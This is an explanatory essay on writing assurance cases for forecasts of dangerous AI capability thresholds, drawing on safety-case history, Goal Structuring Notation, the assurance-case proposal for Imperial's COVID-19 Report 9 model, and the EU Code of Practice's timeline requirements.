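# Assurance cases for forecasts of dangerous AI capabilities

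## Assurance cases and forecasts of dangerous AI capabilities

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a stated claim holds in a stated context. Engineers write one before a reactor starts up or a new railway system goes into service, and a regulator or customer reads it to judge whether the evidence justifies going ahead. An assurance case for a safety claim is usually called a safety case.

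Developers of advanced AI systems face a similar decision with less evidence. Several companies and some regulators have named levels of AI ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary, such as the ability to give a novice real help in causing large-scale harm. The safeguards take time to build, so somebody has to estimate in advance when a model will reach such a level, and people must act on the estimate before anyone can see whether it was right. Epidemiologists were in much the same position early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when their simulation models were shaping policy. In *Enhancing COVID-19 decision making by creating an assurance case for epidemiological models*, Habli, Alexander and colleagues (2020) proposed that epidemiologists write assurance cases for those models. The method is less obviously suited to forecasts of AI capability.

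### Where assurance cases come from

*Safety Cases*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, traces the use of safety cases to the nuclear industry of the 1950s. Accidents pushed them into wider use. According to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988 led to calls for operators to argue explicitly that their systems were safe.

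The theory came later, in the 1990s, mostly from the University of York and Adelard, a London consultancy. Researchers at both drew on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who argued in 1958 that everyday reasoning rarely works like formal proof. People support a claim with data, and new information can always weaken the step from the data to the claim. The conclusion of an assurance case likewise stays open to revision for as long as the system is in use.

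Bishop and Bloomfield's *A Methodology for Safety Case Development* (1998) lists military systems, offshore oil, rail and nuclear power as fields that required explicit safety cases. The United Kingdom still makes them compulsory in defence, nuclear and rail. *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), part of the Ministry of Defence's online safety manual, ASEMS, defines a safety case as a structured argument and a body of evidence that together make a "compelling, comprehensible and valid" case that a system is safe for a particular use and setting. A safety case may be only a few pages long for low-risk equipment, but it is far longer for a nuclear site. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* cites Licence Condition 23(1), which requires the operator to produce an adequate safety case and identify the limits within which operation is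 safe.

NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* dates these two health software standards to 2009. The manufacturer must share its Clinical Safety Case Report with the organisation that will use the software, such as a hospital. That organisation must then assess the risks of its own setting, as the NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971* explains. Both must do this work because an assurance case, by definition, applies to a particular context, and evidence that software is safe in one context does not automatically carry over to another.

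### A keypad on a medical device

*Eliminative Induction* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2013) illustrates the structure of an assurance case with a medical device whose keypad, if badly designed, could lead users to enter the wrong settings. A claim is a statement in the argument that can be true or false and needs support. The top claim is that the designers have dealt with entry errors caused by the keypad. Two of its subclaims are that users are unlikely to press several keys at once and that the markings on the keys are unambiguous. The evidence for the claim about the markings is a design review that found no ambiguities and logs that show no user errors.

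An assumption is a statement the argument relies on without proving it. A large assumption in the keypad case is that the engineers have thought of every design error that matters. If they have missed one, all the subclaims can be true while the top claim remains in doubt.

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. For example, if the designers changed the keypad after the design review, even an excellent review would have assessed a different keypad. The logs are also open to doubt if too few people tried the device, or if those people were unlike its eventual users. Some doubts call for a confidence argument, the part of the case that explains why readers can trust the evidence. For the design review, this argument would show that the reviewers followed accepted practice for this kind of check.

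### Goal Structuring Notation

A long assurance case is hard to follow in prose, so engineers often draw the argument instead, most commonly in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which began at the University of York in the early 1990s. Its reference document is the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (version 3, 2021). GSN has six main types of node.

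| Node | Shape | What it holds | In the keypad case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim | Keypad markings are unambiguous |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | The reasoning that links a goal to the goals beneath it | Argue over each way the keypad design could cause mistakes |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to a piece of evidence | Results of the keypad design review |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | The scope or background of a claim or strategy | The errors to consider are ambiguous markings, several keys at once, and bounce |
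| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement left unsupported on purpose | The engineers have identified every relevant design error |
| Justification | Oval marked J | A reason for including a claim or choosing a strategy | Expert review is an accepted way to find ambiguous markings |

Arrows with solid heads run from a goal to whatever supports it, and arrows with hollow heads attach the context, assumptions and justifications. Lines of support may not form loops, so no claim can support itself. An assumption attached to a goal applies to the whole argument beneath it. A hollow diamond marks a claim that the author has left undeveloped, so readers can see where the argument is incomplete.

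The first four entries in the last column follow the diagram that Goodenough and colleagues drew. The other two are added for illustration, because their diagram has no assumption or justification node. GSN provides a node for assumptions, but people still have to identify them. The large assumption about design errors was missing from an orderly GSN diagram, and Goodenough and colleagues found it by asking when the subclaims could hold and the conclusion still fail.

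### Why capability thresholds call for forecasts

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a company or regulator has said it expects stronger safeguards. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI uses the term "systemic risk tiers". Thresholds make sense because strict safeguards are expensive and weak models do not need them. Thresholds also set a company's obligations before it has a finished model that it strongly wants to release.

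In 2025, models came close to some of these levels. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) quotes OpenAI's report that several evaluations placed its models "on the cusp" of its high-risk threshold. It also quotes Anthropic's statement that there was "a substantial probability" that its next model might require ASL-3 safeguards, a stricter set of protections. Anthropic activated those protections for a model later that year. Both quoted statements are loose forecasts, because they don't specify how soon a model would cross the threshold or what would have to stay true in the meantime.

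A more exact forecast starts from an indicator, a measured quantity whose trend the forecaster extrapolates, or continues beyond the last measurement. The indicator may be a benchmark score or a time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes skilled people. The crossing date is when a model is forecast to reach the threshold, and the doubling time is how long the indicator takes to double if the trend holds. Lead time is how long it takes to put a safeguard in place after the decision to do so.

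Suppose a company has set a threshold at a time horizon of 64 hours. Its best model has a time horizon of 16 hours, and the doubling time has been four months. Reaching the threshold takes two doublings, so at that rate the crossing date is eight months away. If the safeguard has a lead time of six months, the company has two months to decide.

That calculation depends on the 16-hour figure being right, which assumes that the test measured what the model could do. Getting a model to show its best performance during a test is called elicitation. A model with poor instructions, or without the software tools it would have in real use, may score well below its ability. If better elicitation would have shown a time horizon of 32 hours, then only one doubling remains, the crossing is four months away, and the company should have started work two months ago, even though the extrapolation itself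 contained no error.

Clymer and colleagues build the link between forecast and lead time into their example safety case, which concerns an AI assistant already in use behind safeguards that people keep trying to evade. Two of its claims are that the developer can bring the risk back down within a month of noticing that it is rising towards the threshold, and that the estimated risk one month ahead is still below the threshold. The two periods have to match, since a one-month forecast is little use to a developer who needs three months to respond. Clymer and colleagues describe the month as an arbitrary stand-in for however long a cautious developer expects to need. Their case is also easier than the one above in one important respect, because it forecasts the risk from an assistant the developer can test every day, whereas a forecast of a threshold crossing usually concerns a model that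 nobody has trained yet.

### Putting a forecast into an assurance case

An assurance case can argue for a claim about the future. Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation*, introduce their method with the claim that it will snow in Vancouver tomorrow. They note that the air might hold too little moisture or the temperature might not fall far enough. They answer the doubt about temperature with evidence they accept. For moisture, they point to a storm over the Pacific, which raises further doubts because the wind may change or the storm may never reach the city. They have evidence on both points but leave open a doubt about each piece of it, so the reader gets a forecast along with specific reasons it might be wrong.

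A forecaster can check the claim about snow the next day, and one who makes such claims all winter soon learns which doubts deserved more weight. AI models cross capability thresholds much less often, and by the time one does, the company's chance to build safeguards beforehand has passed.

An assurance case for a forecast would also rest on less credible kinds of argument. ASEMS ranks deductive safety arguments, whose conclusions are already implicit in the evidence, as the most credible. Inductive arguments, which extrapolate beyond the evidence, come next, followed by arguments that rely on expert testimony or custom. A forecast of when a dangerous capability threshold will be crossed is inductive at best, and it also requires judgement about whether the indicator tracks the dangerous ability at all. The case would therefore depend more on assumptions.

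The question is whether an assurance case can make the assumptions behind a forecast of a threshold crossing visible and open to challenge in time to affect a decision that must be made before the outcome occurs.

### Explicit, contestable and accurate

This question is different from whether assurance cases would produce better forecasts, though the two are easy to confuse. An assurance case could achieve one of three separate aims without achieving the others.

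A forecaster makes an assumption explicit by writing it down where readers will find it. "The doubling time will stay at four months" and "current trends will continue" are both explicit, but the second commits the forecaster to very little.

An assumption is contestable if someone other than its author can challenge it with a real prospect of changing the claim or the decision. The wording has to be definite enough for evidence to count against it. The critic needs access to the evidence and enough time before the decision, and someone has to be obliged to answer. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group gives the example of a two-part protection system in which the engineers have assigned one part a higher safety rating than the other. A reader who sees the ratings in the diagram can ask why they suit the hazards, and the engineers may then have to justify them. Publishing a diagram does not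 guarantee such a discussion, so the defence guidance calls for people with direct knowledge of the subject to review the assumptions that evidence cannot replace, long before the final report. It also calls for challenges to the evidence and arguments throughout a system's life "in an attempt to refute them".

Accuracy depends on how the forecast compares with what happens, which for a single crossing date means how close it falls to the real one. The working group cautions that documenting an argument in GSN does not make it true. Open challenge does not guarantee accuracy either, because a fair challenge to an explicit assumption can make the forecast worse. In the invented example, a critic might argue from older data that the doubling time is really six months. The company accepts the point, moves the crossing date from eight months away to twelve, and waits another six months before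 starting work on the safeguard. If the true doubling time turns out to be three months, the model crosses the threshold on the day the work begins.

An experienced researcher's hunch about the crossing date may also prove exactly right, even if nobody else could have told it from a lucky guess when the decision was made. At that point, a reviewer can check whether the assumptions are written down and whether criticism has led to any changes, but cannot yet compare the forecast crossing date with the actual one. The danger is that a clear, well-organised case will earn the trust that only a record of accurate forecasts deserves.

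## The 2020 proposal for COVID-19 simulation models

On 16 March 2020, a week before the UK's first national lockdown, epidemiologists at Imperial College London published computer simulations of the coming epidemic in *Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon et al., 2020). They predicted about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain if neither the government nor the public did anything to slow the virus, a scenario they thought unlikely. At the peak, patients would need more than 30 times as many critical care beds as the country had. Mitigation, which slows an epidemic without reversing its growth, could at best halve the deaths and cut peak demand for those beds by two-thirds, leaving demand at about eight times what hospitals could meet even with emergency capacity. They therefore favoured suppression, which aims to make case numbers fall, in any country able to achieve it.

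The simulation, which Imperial later released as CovidSim, assigns each simulated person to a household and, where relevant, a school or workplace. Infection spreads between people who meet in these places or in the wider community. The team simulated public health measures by changing how often people met. For school closures, for example, they raised contacts within students' households by 50% and contacts in the community by 25%. The team had adapted the program from one for influenza planning. They set contact rates within schools at double those elsewhere because this reproduced how many children caught influenza in past pandemics. They set R0, the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune, to 2.4 based on the early growth of the outbreak in Wuhan.

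Report 9 became the main example in the proposal to write assurance cases for such models.

### Six parts of a policy assurance case

In *Enhancing Covid-19 Decision-Making by Creating an Assurance Case for Simulation Models* (May 2020), Habli, Sujan and colleagues argued that a model with this much influence over policy is a safety-critical system, like flight control software or a pacemaker, and should come with an assurance case. Most of them were safety engineers at the University of York, and one worked in anaesthesia and critical care at a hospital trust in Bradford. The revised version, which appeared in a medical informatics journal in September, adds that NHS standards require an assurance case for health software, but that epidemiological models fall outside those standards because nobody uses the models to provide clinical services.

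They divide the case for a COVID-19 policy into six parts.

| Part | What it holds | For Report 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific evidence | Results from the simulation and other sources | Predicted deaths and bed demand under each combination of measures |
| Scientific argument | Why the evidence supports the conclusion | The 2020 proposal sketches a fragment |
| Scientific conclusion | Advice on what each strategy would do | Mitigation would still overwhelm critical care |
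| Policy argument | Why the conclusion is enough to support the decision | Missing |
| Policy decision | The strategy the government chooses | Suppression, if the government follows the report |
| Confidence argument | Why readers can trust the evidence | Would cover the program, its origins in influenza planning and its inputs |

The May version uses the terms "scientific claims" and "policy claims" for what the September version calls conclusions and decisions. The later wording is better because a government's policy is a choice rather than a claim that can be true or false. Habli and colleagues point out that two countries could accept the same evidence and conclusion and still rationally choose different policies, because they may weigh the economic and ethical drawbacks differently.

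The policy argument has to show how the government weighed the policy's economic, legal and ethical effects, as well as harm to health from other causes, such as late cancer diagnoses. Report 9 has no such argument. Ferguson and colleagues state that they did not consider the ethical or economic implications of either strategy, yet they call suppression the preferred policy option. A reader can follow their reasoning to the conclusion that mitigation would overwhelm hospitals, but justifying a lockdown also requires considerations that the report leaves out.

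Separating the arguments also divides responsibility between scientists and policymakers. In the May version, scientists are accountable for the trustworthiness of their data and results, and policymakers for how they appraised the evidence and the basis on which they chose. Habli and colleagues also ask policymakers to consider claims from any conflicting models, but do not repeat this request in the September version.

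For a simulation, the confidence argument has to cover the program as well as its inputs. In both versions, Habli and colleagues ask for a justification of adapting the influenza model to COVID-19, including whether the original parameters still hold, and cite the Boeing 737 Max accidents as a warning about ad hoc reuse of a design. An obvious parameter to check is the doubled contact rate in schools, since children might not catch or spread a coronavirus as they do influenza. Both versions also quote Neil Ferguson's remark to a newspaper that the code was "all in my head, completely undocumented". In May, Habli and colleagues called the lack of documentation defensible because the team was working to tight deadlines and planned to release the program. The September version omits this defence and adds that high-risk industries often have separate teams write the same program independently,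 to guard against mistakes.

### An illustrative fragment

Both versions include a diagram, in Goal Structuring Notation, of part of the scientific argument for Report 9. The claim in the September diagram is that a particular combination of public health measures will result in a certain number of deaths, with reasonable confidence. Simulation results for the different measures support this claim. The diagram also includes evidence that the influenza model suits COVID-19, evidence from an independent inspection of the code, and evidence that the outputs are reliable. The argument in the May diagram is instead about the good and bad effects of a mitigation strategy, and the diagram refers to a confidence argument without showing it.

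Neither version of the proposal contains a complete assurance case for Report 9 or any other model, and Habli and colleagues describe their September diagram as very simplified. Neither version discusses defeaters, so a critic with a specific reason to doubt the simulation results would have no obvious place to record it. Habli and colleagues also don't say how much confidence would count as reasonable, which a minister choosing between strategies would want to know.

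### The critical care assumption

The proposal's clearest example is the assumption by Ferguson and colleagues that 30% of hospital patients would need critical care, meaning invasive mechanical ventilation or ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body. They based the figure on early reports from the UK, China and Italy, and gave the source as a personal communication from Professor Nicholas Hart. They also broke it down by age, from 5% of patients under 40 to 70.9% of those aged 80 and over. The assumption was therefore explicit but much less contestable, because readers cannot look up a personal communication.

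By the time of the May paper, the figure was clearly too high. Habli and colleagues give two reasons. In many countries "critical care" includes non-invasive treatment, such as a mask that delivers air under continuous pressure, so the reports from abroad probably counted patients who never needed a ventilator. The UK reports reflected initial official advice to "intubate early", which put more patients on ventilators.

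Pawson (2020), in *The coronavirus response*, compares the assumption with a study of 16,749 patients in 166 UK hospitals, of whom 17% needed high-dependency or intensive care. That category includes more than invasive ventilation, so the gap for ventilation alone is probably wider. Pawson also cites several figures from abroad and concludes that none comes near 30%. This is too harsh on the Imperial team, because one of those sources, drawing on Chinese data, reports 15–20% of all cases in hospital and 5% in intensive care, or between a quarter and a third of hospital patients. The assumption was a fair reading of some early reports, although it was wrong for the UK.

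Habli and colleagues write that decision makers needed to know how far they could rely on assumptions like this one, but they don't list the questions a confidence argument should address. Two questions follow from the two causes of the error. The first is whether doctors in Italy, China and the UK meant the same thing by critical care. The second is whether the UK figure reflected how ill the patients were or how hospitals had been told to treat them. A reviewer would also want to know how many patients the reports covered, and how much the conclusions would change if the true share were half as large.

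If the share is 17% and bed demand falls in proportion, peak demand drops from more than 30 times supply to roughly 17 times without any measures, and from eight times capacity to between four and five times under mitigation. Hospitals would be overwhelmed in either case, so the argument against mitigation still holds.

Predicted deaths would change even less. The team set total deaths so that 0.9% of infected people would die (the infection fatality ratio). They assumed that half of critical care patients would die, then adjusted the death rate among other patients to reach that total. Sending fewer patients to critical care would therefore mostly move deaths from critical care patients to other patients. However, some simulated measures start when critical care cases reach a set number, so a lower share of patients in critical care would delay those measures.

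The error mattered far more for deciding how many ventilators to buy. Anyone making a confidence argument would have to specify which use of the model it supports, because the same 30% could be good enough for choosing a strategy but badly wrong for ordering equipment. The claim in the September diagram is about deaths, a result that the critical care assumption barely affects.

### Argument diagrams for a simulation in biology

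Biologists and computer scientists at York had already worked out arguments of this kind in more detail. In *Using argument notation to engineer biological simulations with increased confidence*, Alden, Andrews and colleagues (2015) drew argument diagrams for their simulation of how lymphoid tissue, part of the immune system, forms in the gut of mouse embryos. Their notation closely follows GSN, and they released a free web tool, Artoo, for drawing such diagrams.

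The top claim is that the model is an adequate representation of the biology, with a note of what "adequate" means and what the simulation is for. Four subclaims support it:

- The biological data behind the simulation are adequate.
- The simplifications are appropriate.
- Simulated cells behave like those in a laboratory culture 12 hours into development.
- The simulated cells form clusters like those that appear by 72 hours.

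The diagrams record detailed justifications for individual simplifications. For example, in the accepted account, three signalling chemicals acting on two receptors draw the cells together, but the simulation has one chemical and one receptor. To justify this, Alden and colleagues cite experiments in which blocking one receptor significantly changed how the clusters formed and blocking the other did not. A biologist who disagrees with the simplification can examine those experiments.

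The evidence for the cells' behaviour at 12 hours comes from two statistical tests comparing simulation with laboratory, one for cells within 50 micrometres of a forming cluster and one for cells further away. Neither found a significant difference. The diagram also records why the team chose that test. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because a test on too few cells would also find no difference. A careful reader would ask about the sample size, and the diagram makes it easy to see where that question applies.

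Some claims have no supporting evidence. Nobody had measured the clusters in a way that allowed a numerical comparison, so the team marked the claim about them as undeveloped and relied on the experimental biologists' judgement of their spatial pattern. In a conventional safety case, every claim must eventually rest on evidence, but Alden and colleagues allow gaps because they show where the next experiment is needed. They also acknowledge the risk that a detailed rationale might make other researchers less willing to challenge the results.

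Their task was easier than the Imperial team's in one important way, because they could compare the simulation with cells in a dish before anyone relied on it. An epidemiologist in March 2020 could compare a model with past epidemics and the first weeks of COVID-19, but not with the months the government was deciding about.

### How UK advisers checked and presented models

The UK had several groups of modellers work on the same question as its main safeguard, and did not rely on written assurance cases. The groups met in SPI-M-O, a committee that reported to the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE). *Modelling that shaped the early COVID-19 pandemic response in the UK* (Brooks-Pollock, Danon and colleagues, 2021) reports that at least two groups analysed each policy question independently, and that other members quickly reviewed the methods and data. The chairs and secretariat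 then summarised the results in a consensus statement, usually without combining the numbers. The committee put less emphasis on whether others could reproduce the results, though some groups routinely checked their own code and usually shared it publicly.

*Chapter 5*, the modelling chapter of an independent report on the UK's pandemic response, recommends using at least three models where possible. Agreement between them lowers the risk that a coding error or bias in one model will mislead the government, and disagreement is a reason to investigate. This resembles having separate teams write the same safety-critical program. A submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) adds that "consensus" in SAGE's advice did not mean suppressing dissent. The advice was supposed to explain how certain the scientists were and what made them uncertain.

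The method was weakest when Report 9 came out. At the start of the pandemic, large modelling groups could switch to COVID-19 quickly and smaller ones could not, so according to *Chapter 5* individual results were not checked as broadly as they later were. Using several models also protects less against error if they share an input. A statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) on Imperial's work lists a representation of healthcare demand and disease severity that Imperial's models shared, and has a section on SAGE's adoption of severity estimates. If every group had used the same 30%, their models could have agreed and still all been wrong about beds.

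Results then had to reach ministers. Hadley, Rich and colleagues (2025), in *How does policy modelling work in practice?*, interviewed 27 modellers, advisers and policymakers in 13 countries and found no international standard for using modelled evidence in a health crisis. In the UK, SPI-M-O had one co-chair from academia and one from government, and its secretariat consisted of civil servants with modelling experience. They agreed slide headings with Cabinet Office officials, checking whether policymakers could grasp the implications from the headings alone. This is a sensible way to reach busy people, but a doubt about one parameter is unlikely to reach a minister unless somebody decides to put it in a heading.

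Hadley and colleagues also asked interviewees about their biggest mistakes. The anonymous answers include letting policymakers express more certainty than the models supported, and relying on a single model. Modellers in New Zealand, Australia, Canada and Peru reported some work on the costs and trade-offs of policies, but the UK did none alongside its epidemic modelling. In *A consensus of evidence*, Medley (2022), who chaired SPI-M-O, describes its work as one of several streams of scientific evidence, so others in government may have weighed the costs.

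Evidence to the Inquiry suggests that the modellers could not see how that happened. According to openDemocracy, Medley said in evidence that the government did not share its policies for managing the pandemic or tell the group what outcome it would count as a success. Professor Costello told the Inquiry that officials had asked the modellers only about slowing the spread, not about testing, tracing and isolating cases, according to a summary by NHS Providers. Report 9 did examine suppression, but its five measures did not include contact tracing.

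### Later checks of the Imperial code

Stephen Eglen, a Cambridge researcher, ran the released Imperial code in May 2020 for Codecheck, an initiative that reruns the programs behind scientific papers. His results differed slightly from those in Report 9, mostly by less than 5%. The University of Cambridge announced that the findings were reproducible and that Eglen had not reviewed the epidemiology. *CODECHECK Certificate 2020-011* (Eglen, 2020), which covers another Imperial paper, states in standard wording that such a check does not test whether the original analysis is correct.

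Others soon claimed more for the result. Imperial College London's *BMJ study confirms Imperial COVID-19 projections* said that the check had confirmed the "reproducibility and quality" of the code. Rerunning a program shows that it gives the same answer twice, but a program with a serious mistake can do that too. In an assurance case, the certificate would have to be listed under a specific claim, so a reader could see that it supports the claim about reproducibility and has no bearing on the 30%.

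Horner and Symons (2020), in *Software Engineering Standards for Epidemiological Modeling*, compared the public code with an international standard for high-risk software. They found no public specification or design documents. The code had about 10,000 executable statements, half of them in a single file, and around half of the code had so many nested conditions that errors would be hard to find. It did little to catch implausible inputs. The public code was not the version that produced Report 9, which is an important limit on their assessment. They also did not assess the epidemiological assumptions. They showed that mistakes were more likely than they needed to be, but did not identify one that changed the results.

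In 2021 another group of researchers published a test of how uncertain inputs affect CovidSim's predictions. They reproduced the Report 9 results exactly with the original code, but only in one cloud computing environment and not on a Linux machine. For the uncertainty analysis they used the newer public version. After preliminary tests, they chose the 19 of its 940 input parameters that mattered most, gave each a plausible range, and ran about 3,000 simulations for each of two suppression scenarios.

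They compared the spread of the inputs with the spread of the predicted deaths, measuring each as the standard deviation divided by the mean. In the stricter scenario this ratio averaged 0.195 for the inputs and 0.61 for the deaths, so the simulation magnified the uncertainty about threefold. In the looser scenario it roughly doubled it. Report 9 had predicted 8,700 deaths for the stricter scenario. The average across the new runs was almost twice that, and a few unlikely runs were five or six times higher. Three parameters accounted for about half of the variation: the time before an infected person becomes infectious, the delay before cases isolate, and the effectiveness of social distancing.

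Actual deaths still fit the predicted range poorly in both scenarios. Varying the parameters could not compensate for processes missing from the model, or for a scenario that differed from what the country did. Rice and colleagues (2020), in *Reproducing the long term predictions from Imperial College CovidSim Report 9*, found that the program would have forecast the epidemic well with a higher initial R0. Both results show that a single predicted death toll deserved little confidence, but neither overturns Report 9's main message that the country needed several measures at once and that doing nothing would be disastrous.

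### What an assurance case would have exposed

Anyone writing an assurance case in March 2020 would have noticed the state of the code at once. They would have looked for design documents and an independent inspection to cite, found neither in public, and had to mark the claim that the program worked as intended as undeveloped. A phone call to a hospital in Italy might also have cleared up the confusion over what "critical care" meant there. The effect of the UK's advice on ventilation would have been harder to spot so early, and better figures from thousands of UK patients did not yet exist.

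An assurance case could have shown that nobody had measured how much the model magnified uncertainty. Finding that the magnification was threefold took thousands of runs on a supercomputer and advice from the Imperial team on which inputs to vary. Even without that number, ministers would have benefited from learning that the range was unknown before they treated a single figure as the answer.

Writing assumptions down would have added little where the team had already done so. Report 9 states that 70% of households would comply with case isolation and 50% with household quarantine, and that every school would close. In practice, as Pawson points out, most schools stayed open for vulnerable children and the children of critical workers. A reader could have objected to the assumption about schools in March, but nobody had the job of objecting, and nobody was obliged to reply.

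The six-part structure would have helped most with the gaps in the government's reasoning, at least in principle. A policy argument has to state what the government counts as success and explain why it left some options out, both of which Medley and Costello said the modellers lacked. But the modellers could not write that argument for the government, and Habli and colleagues are more hopeful about transparency among scientists than among politicians.

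The other obstacle was time. Brooks-Pollock and colleagues note that infections in March 2020 were doubling about every three days. At that rate, cases would grow roughly fivefold during a week spent on paperwork. They quote Chris Whitty, the government's chief medical officer, who thought a paper that is 80% right before a decision is worth ten that are 95% right afterwards. Starting a full assurance case for Report 9 from scratch that month would have been a poor use of the team's time.

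CovidSim's developers could have prepared much of the assurance case before the pandemic. The program was based on an influenza model from the mid-2000s, which they could have documented, tested and had others inspect at any point in the following decade. In March 2020, they would then have had to justify only the new inputs and the move from influenza to COVID-19. That document would have been much shorter, and it was the one the government most needed to read.

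## How forecasts of threshold crossings enter decisions

NHS standards did not oblige CovidSim's developers to prepare an assurance case before the pandemic. But AI companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice agree to forecast when their models will reach the next level of danger and to write down the assumptions behind the forecast. The Code is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The Code's rules on severe risks are in its *Safety & Security Chapter*, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. According to the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta had declined to sign as of January 2026.

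### What Measure 1.1 requires

Each signatory writes a Safety and Security Framework, which sets out how it will assess and reduce severe risks. Under Measure 1.1, the company must estimate in its Framework when it will have a model that exceeds the highest systemic risk tier its existing models have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company may draw on surveys or on forecasts it makes with other companies. It must also justify the estimate, "including underlying assumptions and uncertainties".

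The company forecasts when it will have the model, which is usually before it releases it. This is the right date for some safeguards, because thieves can steal an unreleased model. However, the company only has to forecast the next tier up. If its best model is in the first tier, it need not forecast when it will reach the third, even if the safeguards for that tier would take years to build.

Signatory companies must define tiers for at least four risks: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The tiers must be measurable, and for each risk at least one tier must be beyond what the model has reached. Each company must therefore make at least four forecasts.

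Several other measures depend on forecasts. Under Measure 4.2, a company must act before going further with a model if it can reasonably foresee that the risks will "soon" be unacceptable, but the chapter does not define "soon". When the company reviews its Framework each year, it must consider how it expects to develop and use its models over the next 12 months. It must also make its best efforts to collect information from models already in use that would improve its timeline estimates.

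Measure 1.1 requires the Framework to include a high-level description of the safeguards for each tier, but not how long they would take to put in place. A reader who learns that the next tier is a year away therefore cannot tell whether the company can have its safeguards ready in time.

### METR's template

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, wrote *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) as a template that companies can adapt. The stated purpose of its section on timelines is to help deploy safeguards in time. For each risk, the company fills in the probability that it will exceed its current highest tier within some number of months. It then gives the dates by which it sees a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having a model above that tier. The template also has blanks for the justification, assumptions and uncertainty factors. A footnote lists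 four papers on forecasting dangerous capabilities, including one on time horizons.

The template's blanks cover much of what an assurance case would record, but they don't link each assumption to the claim that depends on it. For example, a company could write "spending on computing keeps growing" under assumptions, and a reader would not know which of the three percentiles would change, or by how much, if spending stopped growing.

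The template has no blank for lead times, and its example tier for cyber offence shows why it needs one. A model reaches this tier when, with good elicitation, it can solve half of the hacking challenges that take a typical human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company must have security that would stop most malicious attackers from stealing it, so the security has to be ready by the crossing date. The company must also have a way to check the identity of customers who want the model's advanced hacking abilities, but not until release. It would therefore have to count back each lead time from a different date.

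METR kept the timeline section when it revised the template in November 2025, and added a warning that it does not consider the document state-of-the-art. The Code requires a state-of-the-art Framework, so a company that only fills in the template may not meet the standard.

### What companies have published

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, contains no timeline estimates. OpenAI describes it as the public summary of its Safety and Security Framework, so the full version may include them. The Code allows the public version to contain less than the full one. Signatories must give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these rules, an unredacted Framework within five business days of approving it. They must publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove details that would weaken their safeguards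 or reveal sensitive commercial information.

OpenAI publishes three tiers each for cyber offence, CBRN weapons and loss of control, so readers at least know what the forecasts would be about. It calls its approach to harmful manipulation exploratory and sets out no tiers for it, so there is no threshold crossing to forecast.

OpenAI also treats a model as having crossed a threshold when the company cannot rule out that it has. METR's template notes that the developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think took a similar approach to biological risk. A forecaster could therefore predict either when a model will have the dangerous ability or when the company will no longer be able to show that the model lacks it. The second date may come much earlier, and it depends on the quality of the tests as well as on the model.

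Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has no section on timelines either. Some other companies' policies are older than the Code. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares companies' policies with the Code, using the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and xAI's August 2025 framework. Anthropic has since announced another public document in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025).

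Forecasts of when a model will cross a capability threshold do not seem to have been common practice. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 companies, including Anthropic, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) summarises the comparison and reports that nine of the 12 policies have capability thresholds and nine have requirements on how often to run evaluations. The summary does not mention such forecasts. An individual company could still have published one, since the comparison focuses on what the policies have in common.

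If the forecasts are in the unpublished versions, the AI Office may be the only outsider able to challenge them. It has been able to do so since 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (Lena, 2026) argues that nobody compels companies to disclose choices such as when to stop testing. This is too strong for companies that signed the Code, because they agree to keep track of their key risk decisions and give the information to the AI Office on request, although the Office has to know what to request.

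The AI Office also has to interpret what it receives. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* reports that biological risk evaluations are hard to compare across companies because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. Forecasts will be at least as hard to compare while each company defines its own tiers. In a statement accompanying the Code, the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter wrote that the AI Office had few staff, that they constantly faced urgent deadlines, and that it was nobody's job to follow developments at the frontier of AI. They called for a foresight unit.

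### Testing intervals and safety margins

A company relies on a forecast when it decides how often to test its models, even if it never writes the forecast down. Google DeepMind, for example, sets "alert thresholds" below its capability thresholds. A model that reaches an alert threshold might reach the capability threshold before the next full assessment. To choose the alert level, the company has to estimate how much models will improve between assessments.

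The company in the earlier example had a threshold at a time horizon of 64 hours, a model at 16 hours, a doubling time of four months and a safeguard with a lead time of six months. It had two months to decide. If its next test were six months away and it waited for the result, the safeguard would be ready in 12 months, four months after the forecast crossing.

To avoid this, the company needs an alert level low enough to allow for both the wait until the next test and the lead time:

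alert level = threshold ÷ 2^((testing interval + lead time) ÷ doubling time)

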